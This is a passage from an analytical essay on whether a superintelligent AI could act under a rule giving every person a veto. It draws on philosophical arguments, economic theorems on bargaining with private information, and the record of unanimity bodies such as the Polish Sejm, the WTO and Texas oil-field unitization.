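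Forethought asks whether people would agree on what the best future looks like, which is a harder test than a veto sets. A mosquito release only has to be something that nobody minds. Forethought imagines two rival moral views that each rank improvements by priority, with easily curable diseases at the top and disagreements much further down. Ending malaria is near the top of almost any such list. Extrapolation therefore helps the veto's defenders most with plans like this, and least with plans to reshape civilisation. Even for malaria, though, it has to remove every objection, including those of people who care more about who cures the disease than whether it is cured.

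### Two people who rule out every AI

Cederborg uses this last possibility to construct an argument against any rule requiring everyone's approval. The argument also supports the claim in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that no plan can be a Pareto improvement for billions of people.

Gregg and Jeff each think the other is a heretic. Each believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics as severely as it can, and that a world run by an AI that fails to do this is worse than a world with no AI. Each would also prefer no AI to one that punished him.

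1. Any powerful AI either punishes Jeff or leaves him unpunished.
2. If it leaves Jeff unpunished, Gregg would prefer no AI.
3. If it punishes Jeff, Jeff would prefer no AI.
4. So at least one of them rejects every possible AI, whatever the other eight billion people think.

Step 3 needs only somebody who doesn't want to be tortured, so it doesn't matter that Jeff is also a fanatic. Cederborg agrees that one fanatic and one unwilling target are enough. The second fanatic matters in a stronger version, in which Gregg and Jeff each object to anything that makes a heretic's life better, and their creeds differ so much that every person is a heretic to at least one of them. At least one of them will then object to any improvement in anybody's life, even if everyone starts out in agony. Cederborg admits that people this extreme would be very rare.

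The Gregg example is about whether to have an AI at all. A veto over the actions of an existing AI is a little different, since Gregg has already lost that argument and might see no point in blocking a cure for malaria. One of Cederborg's critics suggested judging each plan against a world in which the AI is switched on but idle. Cederborg replied with a variant of Gregg who thinks an idle AI rules nothing but becomes a wicked ruler when it first acts, so he blocks every action.

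Such people probably exist, though nobody has surveyed for exactly this combination of views. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey of 1,084 people in six countries that counted respondents who met three conditions. They had to agree that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also had to choose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Between 11 and 14 percent met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Random clicking can't explain much of this, because "forever" was the last of 11 options and a careless respondent would also have had to match the other two answers.

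Belief in eternal punishment is even more common. According to a Lifeway Research article (Earls 2021), 29 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 agree that even the smallest sin deserves everlasting punishment, compared with 18 percent of those aged 65 and over. But many of them presumably think that punishing sin is God's business and would be appalled if a machine took it over.

Even people who would create a hell wouldn't necessarily give up everything else an AI could offer if it refused to build one, as Gregg would. In an example from Cederborg's critic, nine heretics and one fanatic share 20 cakes. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he eats and loses a point for each cake a heretic eats. If he gets 11 and each heretic gets one, he comes out two points ahead and everybody is better off. Most fanatics would probably accept a deal like this, since they already trade with people they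 despise.

The construction needs only one person who would still object. If the lowest rate in the survey, 11 percent, held worldwide, about 900 million people would want to create a hell. If one in a million of them also refused every bribe and preferred no AI to a lenient one, there would be about 900 people like Gregg. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, but the expected number would stay above one unless that guess were nearly a thousand times too high.

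Gregg and Jeff's views rest partly on claims about God, and they cannot both be right about whom God condemns. An AI that knew the truth would have to correct at least one of them, and if there is no God it would correct both. This is the best reply to the construction, and it might apply to most religious fanatics, but it doesn't apply to secular ones. Stalin had Trotskyists killed as traitors to communism, and learning the truth about God would not have settled that dispute.

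Cederborg answers that Gregg's conviction is a value, not a belief. Gregg sees an AI that spares heretics as wicked, just as most people see a man who has committed murder as a murderer, whatever he does afterwards. Gregg did not reason his way to this view, so there is no faulty step to correct. Unlike Yudkowsky's Fred, he has no higher principle that condemns his hatred and no wish to outgrow it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* adds that fanatical ideologies commonly forbid their followers to question them, so a fanatic might refuse to take part in the reflection. The essay also notes that some people with cruel impulses would get rid of them if they could, while others regard empathy as a weakness.

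The critic estimated a 20 percent chance that such convictions would not survive extrapolation, and a 20 percent chance that they would leave an AI with no acceptable plan. The second figure is low because the critic expected the extrapolated minds to find a clever way around the problem. Cederborg thinks it would be a mistake for designers to choose an extrapolation method that reliably softened people like Gregg, partly because a method built to rewrite one group's values could have unforeseen effects on everyone else's. Choosing such a method would also mean that the designers had decided in advance which objections should survive.

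Many philosophers and economists think a rule need not count a wish to see others harmed. John Harsanyi, a utilitarian who wanted social policy to satisfy people's preferences, left out those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Ronald Dworkin objected to counting people's preferences about what others should get, because a person whom many others dislike would then count for less. Arbital describes a fallback version of coherent extrapolated volition that removes the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would act without any concern for others if given unchecked power. Yudkowsky thinks this is poetic justice, because people who believe it is fine to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others leave them out that way.

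Excluding malice weakens the construction without quite defeating it. Gregg can say that he takes no pleasure in Jeff's suffering and objects only to living under a wicked ruler. Plenty of decent people care who governs them, whatever the material results. Two such people could wish no one harm but hold incompatible views about what makes an AI fit to rule, and between them they could reject every candidate. A rule that stopped them would have to discount sincere moral objections to being governed by a particular kind of AI, and many supporters of a veto would especially want to protect those objections.

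### Objections that nobody could reasonably make

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a way to discount objections by looking at the reasons behind them. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. Like a veto, this test weighs each person's complaint instead of simply adding up benefits. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as his.

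Scanlon tests a principle by whether someone in a given position would have good enough reason to reject it, compared with the reasons others would have to reject the alternatives, so actual people hold no vetoes. A child who will die of malaria has a very strong reason to reject a principle that lets a stranger block the cure. The stranger in Norway who dislikes the loss of a species has a much weaker reason to reject a principle that allows the cure. Scanlon doesn't let people reject a principle on impersonal grounds, such as the value of a species in itself, although they can appeal to the effect of its loss on their own lives. Jeff's reason to reject a principle that permits torturing him is likewise far stronger than any reason Gregg has to insist on it, however sincere Gregg is and even if his view would survive a million years of reflection.

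The filter therefore removes the objections that extrapolation handles worst, but it can also remove objections that deserve consideration. Derek Parfit argued that Scanlon should let people appeal to impersonal reasons, and someone who thinks species matter in themselves is unlikely to accept that this concern is the wrong kind of reason.

Scanlon's test might also block some large-scale actions. Almost any very large project will kill someone, if only in a road accident. If that person's death is weighed in full against each beneficiary's gain separately, a project that gives billions of people a small benefit is wrong. Elizabeth Ashford raised a problem of this kind in 2003. Johann Frick answered in 2015 that the test should compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky, so a modest benefit to each person can justify a tiny risk to each. The malaria release is an easier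 case, because the people it would save also stand to lose their lives.

Somebody also has to judge what is reasonable. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that Scanlon's theory gets the explanation backwards. In her view, people can reasonably reject principles that allow torturing babies because torturing babies is wrong. Defenders reply that the grounds for rejection can be ordinary burdens such as pain, which people can recognise without first deciding what is wrong. That reply is plausible for Jones and the football match, but it helps less with Burkina Faso's claim that a country should decide for itself which organisms to release, because how to weigh that claim against a child's life is the moral question in dispute.

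This isn't a serious problem for Scanlon, because he was explaining what wrongness is, and each of us can apply the test as well as we are able. But an AI needs a verdict before it acts. Its designers could write down in advance which reasons count, or a court or an elected body could rule on each plan, but either approach would concentrate power, just as ruling on doubtful ballots would. The AI could also make the judgement itself, but then people would have to trust its moral judgement, and they wanted a veto partly because they didn't trust it.

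## Why paying the losers does not reliably win everyone's consent

A defender of the veto could reply that the AI should pay objectors. If an action does more good than harm, the people who gain can give part of their gain to the people who lose, until nobody has a reason to object. They could compensate the bed-net maker who would lose sales to a mosquito release, for example. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument famous in 1960. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who holds which rights, people will make every deal that leaves all of them better off, so a worthwhile action goes ahead even if each person it affects can refuse it.

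Suppose that an action gives each person, with equal chance, either a gain worth 2 or a loss worth 1. In a group of 100 with 50 winners and 50 losers, the gains add up to 100 and the losses to 50. If everyone knows who gains and who loses, each winner can pay one loser 1.20. The winners end up 0.80 ahead, the losers end up 0.20 ahead, and nobody has a reason to veto the action. The same payments would work just as well for 8.2 billion people. Lehrer and Neeman (2000) note in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* that such payments are easy to devise when people's gains and losses are common knowledge.

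### When only you know what you would lose

Now suppose that each person alone knows whether they would win or lose. The group has to ask, and a winner who claims to be a loser collects 1.20 instead of paying it. The only risk is that one more reported loss might stop the action, and the winner would then lose a gain of 2. That risk is serious in a group of two but negligible among billions, so everyone claims a loss. Everyone must then receive at least 1, and nobody has offered to pay.

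Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when everyone must agree, and each person's valuation is private and unrelated to anyone else's, the chance that a worthwhile action goes ahead falls to zero as the group grows, whatever compensation scheme is used. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the action is worthwhile. Rafael Rob had proved a similar result in 1989 for a firm that needs every resident's consent before it builds a polluting plant.

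The theorem covers haggling, auctions, sealed bids and any other procedure, because a coordinator who collected honest reports could reproduce the outcome of each of them. It rests on a few conditions, which Dearden (1997), in *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*, sets out plainly:

- Honesty has to pay, so nobody can expect to do better by misreporting what the action is worth to them.
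- The payments have to balance, so compensation comes from the group's own members.
- Each person may refuse a deal that they expect to leave them worse off than the default.
- The group can't shut anyone out of the benefit.

The example shows how these conditions conflict. Let *W* be the chance that the action goes ahead if a particular person reports a gain, and *L* the chance if that person reports a loss.

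1. A loser expects to lose 1 × *L*, and so must expect at least *L* in compensation.
2. A winner who posed as a loser would collect that compensation and also enjoy the gain of 2 whenever the action went ahead, for an expected total of at least 3*L*.
3. An honest winner expects 2*W* minus a payment. For honesty to pay, the payment can't exceed 2*W* − 3*L*.
4. Winners and losers are equally common on average, so a winner's payment has to cover a loser's compensation. That requires 2*W* − 3*L* ≥ *L*, or *W* ≥ 2*L*.

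So the action must be at least twice as likely to go ahead when a person reports a gain as when the same person reports a loss. Two people can meet this condition by going ahead unless both report a loss. If only one of them wins, the winner pays the loser 1. A winner who lied would have an equal chance of getting 3 or nothing, for an average of 1.5, which is the same as an honest winner can expect.

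In a large group, one person's report rarely changes the outcome. The group can keep *W* at twice *L* only if it limits action to the rare occasions when an unusually large share of people report gains. That share must average at least two-thirds, although only half of people are winners. For *n* people, the chance of a deal is therefore at most e^(−0.0566*n*). The table shows the best any scheme could do if payments had to balance only on average.

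| Group size | Chance that the action is worthwhile | Best possible chance that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
| 20 | 94% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.96% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | less than 1 in 10²⁴ |

These figures assume that whoever designs the scheme knows the odds of winning and losing. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) drops that assumption and considers a profit-seeking firm that guards against the worst cases. Suppose a project costs half a unit per person and each person values it at either one unit or nothing, so it is worthwhile if more than half of them want it. Even if 990 people out of 1,000 want it, the firm's best scheme carries it out less than one time in a thousand. Each additional person who doesn't want it at least halves the chance. A benevolent AI would not seek a profit, so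 these numbers don't apply to it directly, but Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem holds whatever the designer is trying to achieve.

### When neighbours feel alike

People's valuations, like their objections, are not really independent. In Lehrer and Neeman's model, the valuations of neighbours can be closely related, while those of strangers are almost unrelated. The model also drops the assumption that an extra dollar is always worth the same, but it restricts the scheme in two ways. The scheme must be anonymous, meaning that the decision depends on how many people report each valuation and not on who they are, and a large group must decide roughly as an even larger one would.

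Lehrer and Neeman prove that as the group grows, the extent of the change and each person's payment settle at fixed amounts that no longer depend on what anyone reports. Fixed payments can't be aimed at the losers, and the group can't afford to compensate everybody. A large group therefore either leaves things almost as they are or forces the change on some of its members. In one of their examples, three-quarters of people gain from the change and each person's valuation is related only to those of immediate neighbours. The chance that everyone accepts the change falls at least as fast as 1/√*n*, so multiplying the population by 100 cuts the upper limit to a tenth. They think this helps explain why worthwhile reforms so often stall, and they mention the slow spread of agreements to run oil fields jointly.

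### Ways round the theorems

The easiest solution is to drop the right to refuse. *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) shows that a large group can then make efficient decisions with a balanced budget because no single person affects the outcome, which is also why voluntary deals fail. If people pay the same share of the cost whatever they report, they gain nothing by lying. In the example, an AI could ask everyone, go ahead if more than a third reported a gain, and pay nobody. It would get honest answers and make the right decision, but about half of humanity would be worse off.

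*Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) concludes that if people keep the right to refuse, somebody outside the group has to cover the shortfall. A superintelligence might have made enough money to do that. But when only each person knows their own loss, everyone can claim the largest plausible loss, so the price depends on that amount. If it is $10,000, the bill for 8.2 billion people is $82 trillion, well over half of what the world produces in a year. Handing out that much money would also be a large-scale action, which anyone could veto.

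Compensation would cost less if the AI could check people's claims. A bed-net maker's accounts, for example, would show a drop in sales. The theorems are the biggest obstacle to compensation where a loss leaves no record, as when a family says how much it would mind outsiders altering the wetland where it fishes.

Dearden's solution is to exclude people who won't pay. Motorists have less reason to understate what a road is worth to them if they can't drive on it without paying a toll. For benefits that can be withheld in this way, Dearden finds conditions under which a simple auction-like scheme comes close to full efficiency as the group grows. Exclusion might work for a vaccine, but it won't work for a gene drive, which protects everyone in the area whether or not they paid. Exclusion also does nothing for people whom the action harms.

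The theorems can also fail when one person's feelings reveal a lot about everyone else's. Lehrer and Neeman give the extreme case, in which either everybody gains 1 or everybody loses 1. The group can adopt a rule that it acts only if every report is favourable and fines everyone if the reports disagree. A lone liar would trigger the fine, so each person does best to report honestly if the others do. Game theorists call this a "shoot them all" mechanism, and a single careless answer among billions would trigger the fine. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that such cases are common in a free society, because the media already give everyone much the same information about public opinion and a person's own feelings add little to it.

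*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) gives a positive result for large groups using a looser connection between people's harms. A hidden fact, such as how badly a factory's emissions damage the ozone layer, makes everyone more or less likely to suffer. Each person has a veto and never has to pay anything, yet as the group grows, the factory can operate whenever it is worthwhile. In the simplest version, harmed people are compensated only if everyone reports harm. Unharmed people consider this practically impossible, so they gain nothing by lying. Harmed people consider it slightly more likely, and the compensation is large enough to make up for their harm on average.

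The prize has to be enormous. If the share of people harmed is equally likely to be anything from none to all, a harmed person among 8.2 billion has about one chance in 4.1 billion of collecting. The prize might then have to be 4.1 billion times the loss, and everyone on Earth would be owed it at once. In almost every other case, harmed people get nothing. They would consent only because they had to decide before finding out whether they would be paid, and anyone who could still object afterwards would. Pesendorfer also has a more useful but weaker result, which is that the chance of going ahead stays above zero if payments must balance every time and not just on average.

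Other schemes offer each person a bet on what everyone else will report. Neeman (2004) showed that these schemes depend on a person's beliefs about other people revealing exactly what that person wants. Two villagers might have identical expectations about their neighbours but feel differently about mosquitoes, and then the designer can't use the bets to tell them apart. Hellwig adds that such schemes tend to fail if the designer is slightly wrong about people's beliefs.

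A more promising approach is to combine many decisions. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2004), people may report each kind of preference only as often as it really occurs. Someone who can claim a loss in only half of all cases does best to save those claims for real losses. Fang and Norman's *Overcoming Participation Constraints* shows that with enough unrelated decisions, a group can come close to the efficient outcome even if its members hold a veto.

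Luck also evens out over many decisions. If an AI carried out 500 unrelated actions like the one in the example, the average person would come out 250 ahead. Even without compensation, the chance that any of 8.2 billion people would lose overall is about one in 5,000.

Bundling many actions together is probably the best hope for a universal veto, but people would have to accept or reject the whole package. If they could veto single actions, each person would want to block the 250 or so that leave them worse off, and none of the 500 would go ahead. The losses also have to be unrelated and of similar size. Someone who objects to one use of gene editing will probably object to the next fifty, and hundreds of small gains don't make up for losing a child.

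Grüner, in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, questions the theorems' assumption that a vetoed project never goes ahead. If the group would hold a majority vote after a veto, people might accept an efficient scheme they would otherwise refuse, because refusing would no longer guarantee that things stay as they are. For the same reason, one person could no longer stop an action.

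### An AI that already knows the answer

A superintelligence might not need to ask people what they would gain or lose. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, described a consumer to a language model in words and had it shop on the consumer's behalf. From the conversation alone, a seller could work out almost exactly what the consumer was willing to pay. If an AI could do the same for everyone's gains and losses, that information would no longer be private, Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem would not apply, and the AI could propose the payments Coase had in mind.

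The consumer in that experiment was a written profile with no reason to mislead anybody. Once people knew that the AI would pay them according to how upset they seemed, many would exaggerate. A superintelligence might detect the exaggeration, but it would have to judge nearly everyone's feelings accurately, including feelings that people may not understand in themselves.

Making negotiation easier would not be enough, because Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem already assumes that bargaining is free and still rules out agreement in very large groups. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will sharply reduce the cost of searching and bargaining. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a delivery truck's agent offering to pay families on a street where a child has asthma, or choosing another route if their price is too high. In another of his examples, a developer wants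 to put up an ugly building. Each homeowner's agent privately enters the smallest sum its owner would accept, and software combines these sums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that inflating the number would be foolish because it might prevent the deal. That is a reasonable argument for a few neighbours, whose individual answers matter, but it is weaker for a very large group, where one answer is unlikely to change the outcome.

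Even with perfect knowledge, people could still hold out for more than their loss, which is a separate problem that these theorems do not address. *Collective Hold-Up*, by Iaryczower and Oliveros, shows that holding out can cause delay even when nobody has private information, and that people with a stronger bargaining position can end up worse off as a result. More information may even encourage holding out, and *Who Should Know What?* (2026) examines when extra knowledge leads AI agents to demand terms that spoil a deal. An AI that recognised a bluff could ignore it, but then people would no longer have a veto, only a right to fair compensation, like a landowner whose field the government takes for a road.

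Giving people a veto can also make them value what they have more. Krier points out that people often demand far more to give up a right than they would have paid to acquire it. If each loser in the example wanted 3 to give up the right to refuse, the 50 losers would want 150 in total, but the winners gain only 100, so the deal would fail even with full information. Krier leaves open whether an AI agent should correct for this tendency or respect it. Correcting for it would make more deals possible, but some people's agents would accept prices that those people would have refused.

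### Objections without a price

Coase's argument also works only if every loss has a price. A person who thinks it is wrong to wipe out a species may regard payment as a bribe, and offering it can make consent less likely. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear-waste store in their community. About 51 percent said yes, but only about 25 percent did when the question included an offer of yearly compensation. Presumably some people who were willing to accept the store out of duty were unwilling to accept it for money.

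Death is also hard to compensate. People accept higher wages for dangerous jobs, so money can make up for a small risk of dying, but hardly anyone would accept any sum for certain death. Compensation for a risky project therefore works best while nobody knows who the victims will be. An AI that could predict everyone's losses well enough to solve the problem of private information might also be able to predict who would die. Those people would veto the project if they knew, so getting their consent would require the AI to withhold its prediction.

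Paying one person can also upset another. In the models, people care only about their own payments. But Gregg, the fanatic who wants an AI to punish heretics, would object to a cheque for Jeff, whom he considers a heretic. A much more moderate person might object to compensating a factory owner for stopping pollution, on the grounds that the pollution should never have started. And some people, such as a monk who has given up possessions, have no use for a payment.

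Krier accepts that bargaining cannot "price the non-negotiable", such as a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation, and would have the state forbid its use outright. Under a universal veto, each person decides for themselves what is non-negotiable.

A superintelligence could offer more than money. It might cure an objector's illness, or keep a population of the mosquitoes in captivity to win over the Norwegian who dislikes the loss of a species. Such offers could satisfy many people who would be insulted by money, but the AI would have to win over every objector.

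## How bodies that need everyone's agreement have fared

Nobody has ever given billions of people a veto, but parliaments, treaty conferences and owners of oil fields have worked under unanimity rules, some for centuries. Several of them hardly ever reached agreement, even though they had at most a few hundred veto-holders. With so few people who could object, agreement should have been far easier for them than it would be for all of humanity.

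Most of these vetoes belonged to delegates or states, not private persons. A deputy in the Polish parliament spoke for a district, and an ambassador in Geneva speaks for a government. Only the oil-field owners acted for themselves, and many of them were companies.

| Body | Veto-holders | What one of them could block | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish–Lithuanian parliament, 1733–63 | About 200 deputies | Every law of the session | 1 session in 14 passed laws |
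| United States under the Articles of Confederation, 1781–89 | 13 states | Any amendment | No amendments |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states | The start or end of any negotiation | No treaty since 1996 |
| World Trade Organization | 166 members | Any new agreement under its rules | Two new agreements among all members since 1995 |
| Plastics treaty talks | More than 180 states | The text of the treaty | Missed the 2024 deadline |
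| Texas oil fields | A handful to hundreds of owners | Joint extraction from the whole field | 20 percent of output by 1975 |

### The Polish parliament

Under the liberum veto, one deputy could end a session of the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. The laws of a session counted as a single package, so the veto voided all of them. According to *Sejm Rzeczypospolitej Obojga Narodów 1572–1668*, the chamber grew only from 166 deputies to 180, and a lone deputy first stopped its debates in 1652. By then the Sejm had worked by consensus for generations.

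About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no legislation. The historian Jacek Jędruch blamed the liberum veto for 32 of those failures. Most of the failures came late in the period. Under Augustus II, who reigned from 1697 to 1733, 8 of 18 sessions passed laws. *Between Liberty and Crisis* (Perłakowski 2021) describes 14 sessions under Augustus III, of which only the one in 1736 passed laws.

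If each of 200 deputies had decided independently whether to object, the first record would imply one objector per 250 deputies and the second about one per 76. On that assumption, tripling the objection rate would be enough to turn a parliament that passed laws nearly half the time into one that almost never did.

The objections were not independent. Perłakowski reports that French diplomats worked for several years on the principle that every Sejm should fail, and that Russia wrecked the session of 1744, which was meant to enlarge the Polish army. Other sessions failed for smaller reasons. Kazimierz Pac broke up the session of 1701–02 because he had not received a court office. The 1746 session ran out of time after deputies refused to debate by candlelight. Stanisław Poniatowski, who became king two years later, ended a session in 1762 over a minister's son who had obtained his nobility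 illegally.

Other deputies made it hard to object. Mindaugas Šapoka explains in LDK istorija's *Liberum veto* that they pleaded with an objector and threatened him. If he slipped out of the hall, they searched the city and posted guards at its gates to keep him from leaving. They could also pretend not to hear a deputy from a minor district such as Minsk. This pressure stopped deputies who had no powerful backer, but not those whose patron was a magnate or a foreign ambassador.

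Dalibor Roháč argued in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* (2008) that the veto's main effect was to secure religious freedom and domestic peace while much of Europe was fighting over religion. People want that kind of protection from a veto over a superintelligence, and it counts in the rule's favour. Robert Frost, in the Oxford Centre for Intellectual History's *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?*, points out that the Sejm never tried to govern and that it reformed itself in 1791. However, the constitution that abolished the veto was adopted by a "confederated" Sejm, which decided by majority, so the veto-holders never had to agree unanimously to give it up. Šapoka doubts that abolishing the veto sooner would have saved the state, which its neighbours finished dividing up in 1795.

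### Thirteen states and one tax

The American case is a cleaner test because the same country tried to pass nearly the same tax under two different rules. In February 1781 Congress, which had no power to tax, asked the states for a 5 percent duty on most imports to pay its war debts. The Articles of Confederation took effect a month later, and Article XIII required every state's legislature to confirm any amendment. By the autumn of 1782 every state except Rhode Island had ratified the duty, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024). Rhode Island still refused, and in December Virginia withdrew its consent.

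The Center's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024) records that Congress proposed an import duty again in 1783, this time limiting it to 25 years and letting each state appoint the collectors. Rhode Island eventually agreed, but New York did not, according to Chest of Books' *Early United States Tariffs*. The states that ratified had not all agreed to the same terms. *The Incorporation of State-Guaranteed Rights unto the Confederation Government* (2024), also from the Center, reprints the act of Massachusetts, which consented on condition that collectors never search a house at night and that nobody be convicted without a jury or a confession. In 1787 a newspaper writer signing as "A Republican" observed that no state had adopted the plan in full.

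Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 22* (1787), compared Congress to a Polish diet and complained that about a sixtieth of the Union had several times brought it to a halt. He also argued that people feel safe when a decision needs many votes, because nothing improper is likely to pass, but that a foreign power can then block a decision by bribing fewer people.

The new Constitution bypassed Article XIII by taking effect once nine states had ratified it. James Madison admitted in *Federalist No. 40* that this departed from the convention's instructions, but argued that it was absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve. In July 1789 the new Congress imposed a duty of 5 percent on most imports. Rhode Island, still outside the Union, had no say. It joined in May 1790, eleven days after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

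### Treaty talks in 2026

The Conference on Disarmament needs consensus even to settle its programme of work. It still completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. Four years later India blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests, so Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The Conference has not produced a treaty since. In 2009 its members agreed to begin talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, but Pakistan kept the talks from starting. The Conference grew from about 40 members to 65 in the late 1990s. The larger membership may have made consensus harder to reach, though relations among the nuclear powers could alone explain much of the deadlock.

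The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses the weaker form of unanimity, in which only a formal objection from a member who is present counts. Its ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 and left without a declaration or agreement on their main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). India blocked an agreement to make foreign investment easier, which 129 members had approved according to Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels. Srivastava (2026), in *WTO's MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines*, defends India for protecting the consensus system but thinks India should avoid being seen to stand alone.

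The ministers also let a ban on e-commerce tariffs lapse after 28 years, although both the United States and Brazil wanted it to continue for a while. The United States wanted a long or permanent extension, and Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026).

The meeting still adopted a decision on fishing subsidies (Third World Network, 2026), and 66 members went ahead with their own e-commerce agreement. IEP@BU's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future* suggests that this agreement may leave the trading system better off than before.

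In the talks on a plastic pollution treaty, governments have fought over whether a single country should be able to block a decision. A draft rule would allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but oil producers and several other states have refused to accept it, and delegates never settled the dispute. At the Busan talks in 2024, more than a hundred countries wanted limits on plastic production and a much smaller group opposed them. Neither that session nor the next, in Geneva in August 2025, produced a treaty. A one-day session in February 2026 elected a new chair but did not work on the treaty text.

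### Neighbours above the same oil

Oil fields resemble the mosquito release more closely than any treaty does, because oil, like an insect, can cross property lines. It flows towards whoever pumps hardest, so neighbours above the same field race to drain it. They pay for needless wells and lose the underground pressure that pushes oil to the surface. Unitization solves this by having one operator run the whole field while the owners share the proceeds. All the owners can gain, but in 1947 the economist Joe Bain found that no more than a dozen of some 3,000 American fields were completely unitized.

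Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied why in the 1980s. They compared three states:

| State | What a field-wide unit required | Share of output from such units, 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Mostly federal land, where the government pressed for a deal before drilling | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | A large majority of owners, under a 1945 law | 10% | 38% |
| Texas | Every owner | 1% | 20% |

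The states also differed in geology and in how many people owned land above a field, so the voting rule cannot explain the whole gap. The negotiations are better evidence. In seven Texas cases that Libecap and Wiggins studied closely, owners took four to nine years to reach a deal, and five of the seven units ended up smaller than first proposed. Owners rarely disputed that a joint operation would be profitable, but they disagreed about how much oil lay under each lease, which the lease's owner knew better than anyone else. This is the private-information problem from the theorems on large groups, and it arose here with only a few dozen companies. In Wyoming, many owners signed before anyone had drilled, when no one yet knew who held the good leases.

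Operators could proceed without the holdouts, but doing so was expensive. The Slaughter field in West Texas ended up with 28 units, whose operators spent $156 million on 427 extra wells to stop oil from drifting across unit boundaries.

### Bodies that do act

The European Union's 27 governments must all agree on sanctions, and they adopted 19 packages against Russia between February 2022 and October 2025. Hungary objected repeatedly, and the others won its consent by granting exemptions, including one for oil delivered by pipeline. In December 2023, when the EU's leaders wanted to open membership talks with Ukraine, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room at the German chancellor's suggestion and the other 26 agreed without him. These governments meet often and need things from one another, so an objector has reasons to settle or at least to let the others proceed.

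Large package deals have a mixed record. In the trade negotiations that created the WTO, 123 countries worked for more than seven years on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was. They reached a deal in 1994, partly because the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old trade agreement, and any country that rejected the package would have lost the trading rights it had with them. The next round began in 2001 on the same principle, without a comparable threat, and never finished.

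Under the trade system that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. Since 1995, unanimity has been required to reject a ruling instead of to adopt it, so a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Appointing appeal judges still required consensus, however, and the United States blocked appointments until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019.

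Counting silence as assent also helps. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, amendments needed active acceptance by two-thirds of the member countries, and none ever got enough. Under the 1974 treaty, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless the objectors make up more than a third of the members or hold at least half the world's merchant tonnage. Countries have amended it dozens of times since. The change stopped governments that were too busy to reply from holding up amendments, but no single country ever had a veto over them. Under the International Health Regulations, a country that objects exempts only itself. The United States rejected the latest amendments in 2025, and they took effect for most other countries that September.

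The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical standards that computers use to communicate, has published thousands of documents by "rough consensus". Anyone may join a working group and object. The group must address the objection but need not satisfy the objector, so nobody has a veto. A chair judges whether the group has answered each objection. Pete Resnick explained in 2014 that five supporters might prevail over a hundred opponents if the group had answered every technical problem the hundred raised. Engineers who dislike a standard can decline to use it.

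### Why a veto encourages hard bargaining

Buchanan and Tullock expected decisions to take more time and effort as more people had to agree. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, found that the difficulty jumps sharply when everyone must agree. In their model, three or more players divide a sum of money that shrinks with every round of delay. At the start of a round, each player may vow to refuse any share below a chosen minimum. Each vow holds with a fixed probability, and otherwise the player can back down. One player, picked at random, then proposes a division, and everyone votes.

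In Miettinen and Vanberg's bargaining model, players divide a sum, and each can vow to reject any offer below a certain share, though not every vow sticks. Under unanimity, the proposer must satisfy every player whose vow has stuck, so each player is tempted to demand a lot. If too many vows stick, the demands add up to more than the whole sum and the round is wasted. Unanimity always has an equilibrium with delay, and the delay gets worse as the group grows. If the rule instead requires all but one player to agree, delay disappears from every stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which players don't condition their behaviour on past rounds. A player who demands too much then risks getting nothing, because the proposer can leave that player out. Miettinen and Vanberg see the same tactic in Turkey's public conditions for letting Finland and Sweden into NATO, which Sweden waited almost two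 years to join.

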